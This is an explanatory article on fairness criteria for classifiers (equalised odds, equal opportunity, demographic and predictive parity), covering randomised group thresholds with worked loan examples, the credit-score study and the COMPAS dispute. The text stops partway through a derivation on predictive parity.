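# Randomised group thresholds, equalised odds and fairness audits when base rates change

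## Scores, thresholds and three ways to compare groups

Many organisations use statistical models called classifiers to sort people into two classes. A bank might use one to separate loan applicants who will probably repay from those who probably won't, and a court might use one to identify defendants who are likely to be arrested again. A classifier can make more mistakes about one group than another, and the groups compared are usually defined by race, sex or another trait that discrimination law protects. Researchers have proposed several statistical criteria for when such a difference is unfair, and several ways to remove it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) showed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* how to equalise any trained model's error rates across groups by giving each group its own cut-off score and, where that is not enough, picking between two cut-offs at random.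 Their method is a form of post-processing, which means it changes how the model's scores become decisions without changing the model. Whether the error rates stay equal when the population changes depends on a few rates that can be calculated from simple tables of counts.

### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers first give each person a score, a number that is higher when the outcome seems more likely. A lender using credit scores, for example, sets a threshold and lends only to applicants who score above it. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, use an imaginary bank to explain why choosing a threshold is difficult. The scores of people who would repay overlap with the scores of people who would default, so no threshold separates them. With a low threshold the bank lends to many people who default, and with a high one it refuses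 many who would repay. In their example a repaid loan earns the bank $300 and a default costs it $700, so lending to an applicant pays only if the chance of repayment is above 70 per cent.

The "positive" outcome is the one the model predicts, whether good or bad. In lending it is usually repayment, and in pretrial risk assessment it is a new arrest. To "select" a person is to treat them as a positive, which can mean giving them a loan or jailing them before trial.

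### Five rates from one table

Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, invented a group of 60 loan applicants, the orange group, of whom 40 would repay if they all got loans. Their imaginary model sorts the group like this:

| Orange group | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model selects | 28 | 8 | 36 |
| Model refuses | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 60 |

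The table yields five rates:

- The **base rate**, written π, is the share of the group whose true outcome is positive: 40 of 60, or 0.67.
- The **true positive rate** (TPR) is the share of people with a positive outcome whom the classifier selects: 28 of 40, or 0.70.
- The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of people with a negative outcome whom the classifier selects: 8 of 20, or 0.40.
- The **selection rate** is the share of the whole group that the classifier selects: 36 of 60, or 0.60.
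- The **positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of selected people whose outcome is positive: 28 of 36, or 0.78.

TPR and PPV are easy to confuse because both have the same 28 people in the numerator. TPR is those 28 as a share of everyone who would repay, and PPV is those 28 as a share of everyone who got a loan. Medical writers call TPR "sensitivity" and one minus FPR "specificity".

### Moving the threshold

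The counts above are for one threshold. Suppose the lender could also have set it higher or lower, with the results below. Profit is calculated using the imaginary bank's gain of $300 on each repaid loan and loss of $700 on each default. A decision is correct if the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default.

| Threshold | Repayers selected | Defaulters selected | FPR | TPR | Correct decisions | Profit |
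|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above every score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | $0 |
| High | 16 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 34 | $3,400 |
| Middle | 28 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 40 | $2,800 |
| Low | 36 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 42 | $1,000 |
| Below every score | 40 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 40 | −$2,000 |

The high threshold makes the most money and the low one classifies the most people correctly, so which is best depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

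Each row gives a pair (FPR, TPR), called the classifier's operating point for the group. On a graph with FPR along the bottom and TPR up the side, the operating points trace a curve from the bottom left corner, where the lender selects nobody, to the top right, where it selects everybody. This curve is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a term from signal detection theory. A perfect classifier would select every repayer and no defaulter, which would put it in the top left corner. Random guessing gives points on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. A score that ranks people well bends the curve away from that diagonal towards the top left corner. The same score may rank one group's members better than another's, so each group has its own ROC curve.

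Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, recommended these graphs because they show how a classifier behaves regardless of how common positives are. The most profitable point on the curve does depend on how common positives are, because the expected cost of an operating point weights missed positives by π and false alarms by 1 − π. If four in five orange applicants repaid instead of two in three, and the curve stayed the same, the imaginary bank would earn the most at the low threshold and, among the three middle rows, the least at the high one. A lender that resets its thresholds after such a change also changes any error rates it had previously arranged.

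### What the groups can complain about

Garg and colleagues add a blue group of 40 applicants, half of whom would repay. The model selects 8 of the 20 repayers and 4 of the 20 defaulters.

| | Orange | Blue | Criterion that requires equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.67 | 0.50 | none |
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.30 | demographic parity |
| TPR | 0.70 | 0.40 | equal opportunity; equalised odds |
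| FPR | 0.40 | 0.20 | equalised odds |
| PPV | 0.78 | 0.67 | predictive parity |

(The running text of *Fairness Metrics* has the two false positive rates the wrong way round; the counts give 0.40 for orange and 0.20 for blue.)

**Demographic parity** holds when the selection rate is the same in every group. It addresses the complaint that the bank lends to 60 per cent of orange applicants and only 30 per cent of blue ones. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, list reasons for looking at decisions alone. Sometimes one decision is better for the person whatever the outcome would have been, as release is better than detention. Sometimes nobody can observe the outcome, or it is recorded less accurately for one group than another, which makes any error rate computed from those records suspect.

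Hardt and colleagues thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A bank could choose carefully among orange applicants and carelessly among blue ones and still comply, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. The criterion also rules out a perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. In this example, a perfect classifier would violate demographic parity because it would lend to exactly the people who repay, who make up 67 per cent of the orange group and 50 per cent of the blue.

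They proposed two criteria that start from the outcome instead. **Equal opportunity** holds when TPR is the same in every group, whatever the FPR. It addresses the complaint of a blue applicant who would have repaid but had a 40 per cent chance of a loan, when an equally reliable orange applicant had a 70 per cent chance. **Equalised odds** holds when both TPR and FPR are the same in every group, which puts every group at one operating point. It addresses the wider complaint that people with the same outcome face different odds because of their group. The condition on FPR matters a great deal in a courtroom. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as the viewpoint of "innocent" defendants, who would not be arrested again and want the same chance of release as equally harmless members of other groups. The condition may look odd in lending, where it protects a defaulter's chance of getting a loan.

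A perfect classifier always satisfies equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues counted this in the criterion's favour, because improving accuracy can then also improve fairness. They also argued that the criterion moves the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better data about the people for whom the model predicts poorly. Whether that incentive works depends on the institutions that use the model.

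**Predictive parity** holds when PPV is the same in every group. It addresses the complaint that selection means something different from group to group. Here, 78 per cent of the selected orange applicants repay and 67 per cent of the selected blue ones do, so the bank's approval is a less reliable sign of repayment for blue applicants. Mitchell and colleagues associate this criterion with the decision-maker, who knows the prediction when deciding and learns the outcome later, if ever. A judge, for example, would want "high risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant.

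The imaginary model fails all four tests, and it generally can't be changed to pass them all at once. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that when base rates differ, an imperfect classifier with equal PPV cannot also have equal error rates.

### Two identities

Two short equations connect the rates within any one group. A classifier selects some people rightly and some wrongly. The rightly selected are a share π·TPR of the group, and the wrongly selected are a share (1 − π)·FPR, so

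selection rate = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR.

For the orange group this is 0.67 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.40, which comes to 0.60, as the table has it. PPV is the rightly selected as a fraction of everyone selected:

PPV = π·TPR / selection rate.

Garg and colleagues derive the same relation by counting the people correctly selected in two ways. Those 28 people are 78 per cent of those the model selects, who make up 60 per cent of the group, and 70 per cent of those who would repay, who make up 67 per cent of the group.

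Asiaee and Aryan (2026) write out both equations in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* and use them to sort the criteria. Equalised odds and equal opportunity compare rates that don't depend on π, because TPR is calculated only from people with a positive outcome and FPR only from people with a negative one. The selection rate and PPV both depend on π. At a fixed operating point, the selection rate changes linearly with the base rate, with a slope of TPR − FPR. For the orange group the slope is 0.30, so a fall of ten percentage points in the base rate lowers the selection rate by three points. A classifier that separates positives from negatives more sharply has a steeper slope, which makes demographic parity more sensitive to a change in one group's base rate.

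PPV rises along a curve as the base rate rises, and the effect can be very large. The medical guide *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives an example with a sensitivity of 90 per cent (a TPR of 0.90) and a specificity of 80 per cent (an FPR of 0.20). Where half the population has the disease, 82 per cent of the people who test positive are ill. Where one person in twenty has it, only 19 per cent are. The example uses the same test with the same error rates in both places, but according to the guide, sensitivity and specificity carry over only between similar settings and similar patients, with the same standard for deciding who is really ill.

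### What an audit checks

A fairness audit measures one or more of these gaps between groups and compares the result with a limit. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) give the example of a regulator who lets a bank's approval rates differ between two groups by at most some tolerance δ. An outside auditor submits applicant profiles to the bank's system, records the decisions and tests whether the gap exceeds δ. The auditor needs no access to the model's workings. Some audits are internal. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes a common form, a document that compares several ways of reducing group disparities and recommends one before the institution deploys the model.

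To check demographic parity, an auditor needs to know each person's group and the decision they received. Equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity also require the true outcome. With two groups, eight counts are enough to check all four criteria. In the loan example, four of these are for the orange group and four are for the blue group.

Those counts can be hard to get. Most institutions that run audits have incomplete group labels because they never collected them, people decline to give them or the records are inconsistent. Outcome data is often even scarcer, because a bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. An audit of equal opportunity also has a smaller sample because it includes only the positives. In the loan example, it would use 40 orange and 20 blue applicants, while an audit of demographic parity would use 60 and 40. Pitsiorlas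 and colleagues found that equal opportunity audits needed considerably more data to reach a conclusion.

Even with complete counts, a test that uses only outcomes, groups and scores cannot distinguish between some situations that most people would judge differently. Hardt and colleagues constructed two such situations with identical statistics. In one, the most accurate score depends partly on a trait that merely stands in for group membership, such as the language a family speaks at home. In the other, it depends on wealth, which directly affects repayment.

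An audit's verdict also applies only to the people in the audited data. Pitsiorlas and colleagues limit theirs to the cases they tested, but a regulator or a hospital wants to know about the people the model will be used on next year. Asiaee and Aryan describe a hospital whose model, trained on data from 2019, satisfied equalised odds across demographic groups. By 2023 the disease had become much more common in one group and had stayed level in another. The model's error rates may no longer be equal across the groups, because the definitions of TPR and FPR allow these rates to change when π does, though they don't require it. The rates stay the same if the ill members of each group have the same mix of symptoms and test results as that group's ill members had in 2019, and the same is true of the healthy members.

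## Credit scores: equalising error rates with randomised thresholds

In the method of Hardt and colleagues, a lender works out a rule from past applicants' scores, groups and true outcomes. It then applies the rule using only a new applicant's score and group, without going back to the income, job history or other data behind the score. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), researchers now use this kind of post-processing as a standard tool, often as a first step before they pursue other goals. However, the lender must use each applicant's group to make its decision, which the law may not allow.

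### Adjusting a yes-or-no prediction

The simplest case is a model that outputs only "approve" or "refuse". For each group the lender chooses two probabilities: p, the chance of a loan for someone the model approves, and q, the chance of a loan for someone it refuses. If the model's own rates for the group are TPR and FPR, the new rates are

new TPR = p·TPR + q·(1 − TPR)

new FPR = p·FPR + q·(1 − FPR).

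The lender follows the model when p = 1 and q = 0, and ignores it and decides at random when p = q. By varying both, it can move the group's false and true positive rates to any point in a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (FPR, TPR), (1, 1) and (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR). It reaches the last corner by always doing the opposite of what the model recommends.

With two groups, the lender chooses four probabilities. Each must lie between 0 and 1, and together they must give both groups the same new TPR and the same new FPR. The lender wants the choice that meets these constraints at the lowest expected cost. The rates and the cost are weighted sums of the four probabilities, with known weights, so this is a linear program, which ordinary software solves quickly.

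The example of the orange and blue loan applicants is small enough to work out by hand. The model's operating point was (0.40, 0.70) for the orange group and (0.20, 0.40) for the blue group. The best points that both groups can reach lie on two line segments, from (0, 0) to (0.25, 0.4375) and from there to (1, 1). With the same gain and loss per loan as before, the lender's expected profit is highest where the segments meet. That profit is $875 on the 100 applicants, compared with $2,400 before the adjustment.

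To get both groups to that point, the lender approves five in eight of the orange applicants whom the model approves, picked at random, and none of those it refuses. It approves every blue applicant whom the model approves and one in sixteen of those it refuses, also picked at random. Blue repayers' chance of a loan rises from 0.40 to 0.44, while orange repayers' chance falls from 0.70 to 0.44. The gap therefore closes mostly because the lender turns away orange applicants who would otherwise have got loans.

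### From scores to a common operating point

A score contains more information than a yes-or-no prediction, so a lender can usually do better by starting from the score. If every group has the same operating point at every threshold, a single threshold for everybody satisfies equalised odds. Otherwise, the lender can try a different threshold for each group, but this satisfies equalised odds only at points where all the groups' ROC curves meet. The curves may meet only at the two ends, where the lender approves nobody or everybody.

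A lender can reach many more operating points by choosing between two thresholds at random. Suppose it applies a lenient threshold to an applicant with probability p and a strict one with probability 1 − p. A repayer's chance of a loan is then a weighted average of the two TPRs, and a defaulter's chance is the same weighted average of the two FPRs. The group's operating point therefore lies on the straight line between the two thresholds' points, a fraction p of the way from the strict one to the lenient one. The lines between all such pairs of points fill the group's ROC hull. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) uses the same fact to search over operating points instead of thresholds.

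Equalised odds requires one operating point for all groups, so the lender overlays the hulls and keeps the region they share. The upper edge of this region follows whichever group's hull is lowest at each FPR. The lender then looks along that edge for the cheapest point. If π is the base rate among all applicants, the expected cost per applicant is

(1 − π)·FPR × (cost of a false positive) + π·(1 − TPR) × (cost of a missed positive).

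Hardt and colleagues find the minimum by ternary search, which repeatedly throws away a third of the range where the minimum can't be.

The last step is to bring each group to the chosen point. One threshold is enough if the group's ROC curve passes through that point, and any other group needs two. Members of a group with two thresholds get a loan if they score above the upper one, get a loan with probability p if they score between the two, and are refused if they score below the lower one. Two thresholds are always enough for a continuous score, because the graph has only two dimensions.

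We need the base rate only to find the point with the lowest expected loss, not to construct the hulls or set the probability of randomising between thresholds.

### What the coin does to the better-predicted group

Suppose three thresholds give group A the (FPR, TPR) operating points (0.1, 0.5), (0.3, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.9). The score predicts less well for group B, which reaches (0.3, 0.7) with one threshold, and the lender has chosen this point as the target for both groups. Group A's middle threshold has the right FPR but too high a TPR. The target is halfway between the points for A's strictest and most lenient thresholds, so the lender tosses a fair coin for each member of A to decide which of those two thresholds to apply.

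If A has 100 positives and 100 negatives, this is how they fare:

| Score of group A member | Positives | Negatives | Chance with middle threshold | Chance with the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the strictest threshold | 50 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Between strictest and middle | 30 | 20 | 100% | 50% |
| Between middle and most lenient | 10 | 20 | 0% | 50% |
| Below the most lenient | 10 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
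| Expected number selected | | | 80 positives, 30 negatives | 70 positives, 30 negatives |

With the coin flip, the lender rejects 15 of the 30 positives just above the middle threshold and accepts 5 of the 10 just below it. This makes group A's TPR ten points lower than it would be with the middle threshold. The lender still selects 30 negatives, and nobody in group B is better off.

The lender could also bring A to the same point, (0.3, 0.7), by applying the middle threshold to a randomly chosen 80 per cent of A's members and giving each of the rest a 30 per cent chance of approval, whatever their score. Even the highest scorers could then be refused. Equalised odds fixes the two rates, but the lender still chooses which applicants are exposed to chance.

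### Why equal opportunity needs no coin

Equal opportunity only requires the groups to have the same TPR, which is the height of their operating points on the graph. Every ROC curve rises from 0 to 1. If a group's curve has no gaps, it reaches every TPR in between, so the lender can set that group's threshold where the curve reaches the chosen TPR.

In the example, A's threshold would go between the strictest and the middle one. If A's curve is straight between those two points, A reaches a TPR of 0.7 with an FPR of 0.23, while B's FPR stays at 0.30. The lender keeps the benefit of its better predictions about A and makes fewer bad loans there. But a defaulter in A has a smaller chance of getting a loan than a defaulter in B, which violates equalised odds.

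Choosing randomly between two thresholds can still help when a score takes only a few values, which leaves gaps in the ROC curve, or when the curve dips below a straight line between two of its points.

### Two optimality results

Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is perfect, adjusting a classifier afterwards can do at least as well as designing it to be fair from the start. A perfect score, which they call the Bayes optimal regressor, is a person's true probability of a positive outcome given their group and everything recorded about them. Their Proposition 5.2 applies to any loss function and to any fairness criterion that depends only on the joint statistics of outcomes, groups and decisions, including demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity. For each such criterion, some rule based only on the perfect score and the group does at least as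 well as every other classifier that meets the criterion.

Any classifier that meets the criterion, however many features it uses, can be replaced by a rule that uses only the applicant's group and perfect score. The rule draws a random set of features from people with the same group and score as the applicant, then gives the applicant the decision the classifier would make on those features. People with the same group and perfect score are equally likely to repay, so the replacement changes neither the error rates nor the expected loss.

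Real scores are imperfect, and Theorem 5.6 covers those that come close. For a given threshold, group and outcome, compare the share of people whose real score is above the threshold with the share whose perfect score is. The largest such difference, over all thresholds, groups and outcomes, is the conditional Kolmogorov distance, d_K. If no mistake costs more than 1, then

expected loss of the adjusted classifier ≤ expected loss of the best equalised-odds classifier + 2√2·d_K.

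The constant comes from the geometry of the ROC graph. An error of d_K in both rates moves a group's operating point by at most √2·d_K. The two groups' points may move in different directions, and a new point that both can reach may be up to 2·d_K from the old one. If costs are at most 1, moving the operating point changes the loss by at most √2 times the distance moved.

The adjusted classifier's expected loss is guaranteed to be within about 0.03 of the best possible if d_K is 0.01, but only within 0.28 if d_K is 0.1, which isn't much use when the worst mistake has a loss of 1. A lender can't calculate d_K for its own score, because it would need the perfect score for comparison.

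The theorem also assumes that the joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes is known. Hardt and colleagues ignore sampling error, arguing that a few rates are easy to estimate from reasonably balanced data. The comparison includes only other classifiers that satisfy equalised odds, all of which may be poor. Experiments are needed to determine whether retraining an imperfect model would do better.

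### The credit study

Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 TransRisk scores from 2003. These credit scores come from the bureau TransUnion and range from 300 to 850. The data cover four racial groups: Asian, black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months.

Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for prime-rate loans, and 18 per cent of people at that score defaulted on some account. The study therefore used a hypothetical lender that profits on applicants whose chance of not defaulting is above 82 per cent. For this lender, approving a defaulter costs about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as refusing a non-defaulter. The chance of default on any one new loan was much lower, about 2 per cent, but the broader definition of default made the differences between the criteria easier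 to see.

The study compared the most profitable version of each of five rules:

| Rule | How it sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | one per group, at the score where 82% of that group do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | the same one for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | one per group, with equal TPR | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | two per group and a coin, with equal TPR and FPR | 80.2% |
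| Demographic parity | one per group, with equal selection rates | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule barely reduced the lender's profit, but it left black non-defaulters much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Demographic parity made black non-defaulters the more likely to qualify. Equal opportunity reduced profit by 7.2 per cent from the maximum, less than a quarter of the reduction under demographic parity, and equalised odds reduced it by 19.8 per cent. No lender put these rules into practice. The percentages are calculated from past records and one assumed break-even point, and a different break-even point would change them.

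### The worst-predicted group sets the limit

Equalised odds costs the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity here because the scores predict default better for some groups than for others, and best for the white majority. The common operating point can't lie above any group's hull, so the lender has to classify everyone as badly as it classifies the group whose defaults are hardest to predict.

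Which group needs only a single threshold depends on the point the lender wants. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, reworked the same data to maximise correct decisions instead of profit. Hispanic applicants had the lowest curve at the best common point, so they needed a single threshold and every other group needed randomised thresholds.

Equalised odds holds every group to the ROC curve of the group whose repayment is hardest to predict, even if that group makes up only 1 per cent of applicants. Under equal opportunity, a small group with poor predictions reduces the lender's profit only slightly, because the other groups keep their better predictions.

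Hardt and colleagues count it in the criterion's favour that it gives lenders an incentive to collect better data, and this high cost strengthens that incentive. A lender that only maximises profit may decide that a small group isn't worth learning to classify. Under equalised odds, it loses money on all its customers until it predicts better for that group.

But people other than the lender also lose out in the meantime. Group A's TPR fell by ten points in the example above, and in the credit study equalised odds made it slightly harder for non-defaulters of every race to get a loan. The study recommends looking for better features and more data first, and adjusting the decisions only when that is no longer possible.

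### The objection to the coin

Under this method, two applicants of the same race with the same credit score can get different decisions, and so can one applicant who applies twice. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, give this as one reason a random classifier may be undesirable. Applicants can also easily exploit the method by reapplying. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of approval who applies three times, with a new random draw each time, has an 87.5 per cent chance of being approved at least once.

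Small and colleagues worked out how randomising the thresholds would affect people in the credit data. The scores in that data are on a different scale from the usual 300 to 850.

| Group | Never approved below | Always approved from | Chance in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| Black | 23.5 | 85 | 97.2% |
| Asian | 35.5 | 49 | 72.8% |
| Hispanic | 30 | 30 | no coin |

They make three objections to these numbers. First, the score makes no difference between the thresholds. A white applicant with a score of 25 has the same chance of a loan as one with 49.5, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. Second, the chance jumps at each threshold. A white applicant with 24.5 has no chance, while one with 25, who is almost equally likely to default, has a 50 per cent chance. Third, no white applicant can have a 97.2 per cent chance and no black applicant can have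 a 50 per cent chance. They propose a new criterion, "individual odds", to rule this out.

The complaint about jumps is based on individual fairness, the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. In its usual mathematical form, the difference between two people's chances of getting a loan must be no more than some fixed multiple of the difference between the people. Any sudden jump breaks this condition, and an ordinary threshold breaks it by more, because the chance goes from 0 to 100 per cent at a single score.

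*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) proves a version of this for applicants who can spend effort or money to improve their features. Under fairly general conditions, a fixed threshold always violates individual fairness. Drawing the threshold at random can restore it, as long as the probability is spread out enough that no single value is too likely. The coin does not meet this condition because it puts all the probability on two values. So the complaint about jumps is a reason to spread the randomness out, not to go back to a single threshold.

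The complaint about ignoring the score is harder to answer. The white applicants who share a 50 per cent chance of a loan differ widely in their risk of default, and the lender ignores information that distinguishes them. The complaint about individual odds seems the weakest, and Small and colleagues call their new criterion relatively weak. If the groups' error rates are already equal, it isn't obvious what an applicant loses because only another group can receive a particular chance of a loan.

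### Smoother chances

Small and colleagues kept the randomness but let the chance of approval rise steadily with the score, from 0 at the lower threshold to 100 per cent at the upper. They tried four curves for this rise and chose new thresholds for each to keep the groups' error rates equal.

Accuracy barely changed. For white applicants, 82.42 per cent of decisions were correct with the original coin, and between 82.43 and 82.44 per cent with the four curves. The remaining gap in equalised odds was less than 0.0002 for every group, compared with 0.28 when each group had its most accurate threshold. A white applicant with a score of 49.5 was now between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as one with a score of 25, depending on the curve.

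Two people with the same score can still get different decisions, and some curves make decisions random over a wider range of scores. With straight lines, that range grew from 25 to 42.5 points for white applicants but shrank from 61.5 to 22 points for black applicants.

Research funders have had a similar problem. Several fund the best proposals, reject the worst and give those in the middle equal chances in a lottery, which amounts to two thresholds with random selection between them. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested such designs on real reviews from the Swiss National Science Foundation and two machine-learning conferences. Changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance of selection by more than 0.3.

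Under their alternative, a candidate's chance of selection rises in a straight line with the score, with limits at 0 and 1. The funder chooses the slope, then shifts the line up or down until the chances add up to the number of grants. In one example with four candidates and two places, the chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. A gentler slope makes the result less sensitive to any one review but selects weaker candidates on average. The design does not constrain error rates between groups, so a lender would have to add that constraint, as Small and colleagues did.

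### Fixed rules in place of a coin

Another reply is to replace the coin with a fixed rule that has nearly the same overall effect. Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, studied how closely a fixed classifier can imitate a random one. Their method uses a hash function, a formula that turns a person's record into a number that looks random, and takes that number as the person's threshold. The same record always gets the same answer, so reapplying with it gains nothing. Over a large and varied population, the selection rates are close to those of the coin.

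Two nearly identical records get unrelated numbers. Wu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this is almost as unfair to similar people as possible. The method also seems open to abuse, since an applicant who changes a trivial detail may get a new number.

Wu and colleagues compare this with drawing one random threshold and applying it to everybody. Similar people then usually get the same decision, but the group's rates vary more from one draw to the next. In the two-group example, a single toss for all of group A would put it at either (0.1, 0.5) or (0.5, 0.9). Its average would be (0.3, 0.7), but it would not have the same error rates as B in any single round, so an auditor who looked at one round would find a violation. Wu and colleagues also offer a compromise, a kind of hash function that tends to give similar numbers to similar people. It keeps the overall rates close to the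 original and gives up only a modest amount of individual fairness.

More recent work suggests that fair classifiers may not need much randomness. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's score for each possible decision to account for fairness, then choose the decision with the highest adjusted score. They prove that an optimal rule needs randomness only to break ties. The version they use in practice is random in principle but almost always picks the highest-scoring decision. Making it deterministic may reduce accuracy somewhat or push the gap between groups slightly over the permitted limit.

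Their setting differs, though, because they allow a small gap between groups and their classifier doesn't use a person's group when it decides. For group A in the example, the common point lies below the ROC curve, so no single threshold can reach it. A fixed rule based on A's scores could reach it only by refusing some people while approving others who scored lower. Unless the lender accepts unequal error rates, it must either do that or use some randomness.

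### The case for lotteries among near-equals

Some philosophers think that chance can make a decision fairer. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on John Broome's theory of fairness. In this theory, a person has a claim to a good if fairness requires that they get it, for example because they need or deserve it. When there isn't enough to go round, a person still has a claim even if someone else's is slightly stronger. If one patient has a 51 per cent chance of surviving with a donated kidney and another has 49 per cent, always giving it to the first treats the second as if they had no claim. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims gives both patients a chance of getting the kidney, and Broome considers that chance the next best thing to getting it.

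The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a lottery can be very unfair when one claim is much stronger than another. If one patient had a 99 per cent chance of survival and the other had 1 per cent, it would be terrible for the second to win. Jain and colleagues accept this and propose a partial lottery. The strongest claims succeed automatically, the weakest fail, and only people near the cut-off enter the draw.

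They tested the partial lottery on 2003 Swiss data about 78,294 unemployed people. A model predicted who would stay unemployed for at least a year, and the imagined programme had places for a quarter of the people. Half the places went to those with the highest predictions. A weighted lottery allocated the rest among people between the 62.5th and 87.5th percentiles. Utility, measured as the share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed for at least a year, fell by just 0.8 per cent.

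Another reason they give for randomising is that when many decision-makers rely on the same model, its mistakes shut the same people out everywhere. In simulations with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery that reduced expected utility by 2 per cent cut the number of people whom every decision-maker refused by over 20 per cent. This reason applies well to credit scores, because lenders that share a score but randomise independently would spread their refusals in a similar way.

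This argument supports a steadily rising chance better than it supports the original coin. Broome's theory requires that people with stronger claims get better chances, but the coin gives everyone between the two thresholds the same chance. It is also less clear that loans are scarce in the way kidneys are, since a bank can often lend to every applicant it expects to repay. The lender also uses the coin for a different purpose, which is to make predictions about one group as inaccurate as those about another, so any respect for individual claims is a side effect.

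Jain and colleagues also exclude criminal justice. They think it would be unfair to randomise the result, because defendants don't compete for a limited supply of acquittals and each has a right to be judged on their own case. Small and colleagues calculated the effect of randomising in criminal cases, using data on COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some US courts consult. Every white man with a score from 24 up to 41 would have the same 11.6 per cent chance of being classified as high risk, although men at the top of that range were almost twice as likely to reoffend as men at the bottom.

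## COMPAS: why the three criteria conflict

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of a new arrest. Broward County in Florida mainly uses it to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores through a public records request and reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, analysed the same data and disagreed.

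ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for defendants with two years of follow-up. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction of a new arrest. Here, "selected" defendants are those who scored 5 or more.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
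| New arrest, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| TPR | 72% | 52% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected to the error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score. Among those who were, COMPAS missed a far larger share of the white defendants. Northpointe pointed to the last row, where a new arrest followed a higher-risk score about equally often in both groups, so the score meant nearly the same thing for each. *Response to ProPublica*, which the company published under its later name, Equivant, objects that ProPublica's statistics took no account of the groups' different base rates. No TPR or FPR does, and that isn't obviously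 a fault.

Some critics also thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* tested the other possible cut-offs. PPV was about equal for black and white defendants at ProPublica's cut-off and every higher one, but their error rates differed at every cut-off. The paper also calculates how this difference could affect sentences. If each defendant scored as higher-risk served an extra ten months, then on ProPublica's figures, among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants would serve an average of 2.1 months more than white defendants.

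Both sides' figures were correct. The two identities for selection rate and PPV show why no adjustment of the scores could have satisfied both sides.

### Equal error rates with unequal base rates

In the earlier example, the lender used a coin to bring group A to the operating point (0.3, 0.7), which group B reached with a single threshold. Group A had 100 positives and 100 negatives. Suppose group B also has 200 members, but only 40 are positives.

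| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Positives selected | 70 of 100 | 28 of 40 |
| Negatives selected | 30 of 100 | 48 of 160 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| PPV | 70% | 37% |

The groups satisfy equalised odds and fail both other criteria. To see that this is no accident, write the selection rate of each group as π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR and subtract one from the other. del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, do this for any classifier with equal error rates. The result simplifies to

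difference in selection rates = (π_A − π_B) × (TPR − FPR).

Under equalised odds, the gap between the two groups' approval rates here is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 percentage points. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the lender is as likely to approve a defaulter as a repayer, so its decisions carry no information about repayment. A useful classifier therefore can't satisfy both equalised odds and demographic parity when base rates differ.

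For predictive parity it is easier to work with odds. Among the people selected, the ratio of positives to negatives is

PPV / (1 − PPV) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR.

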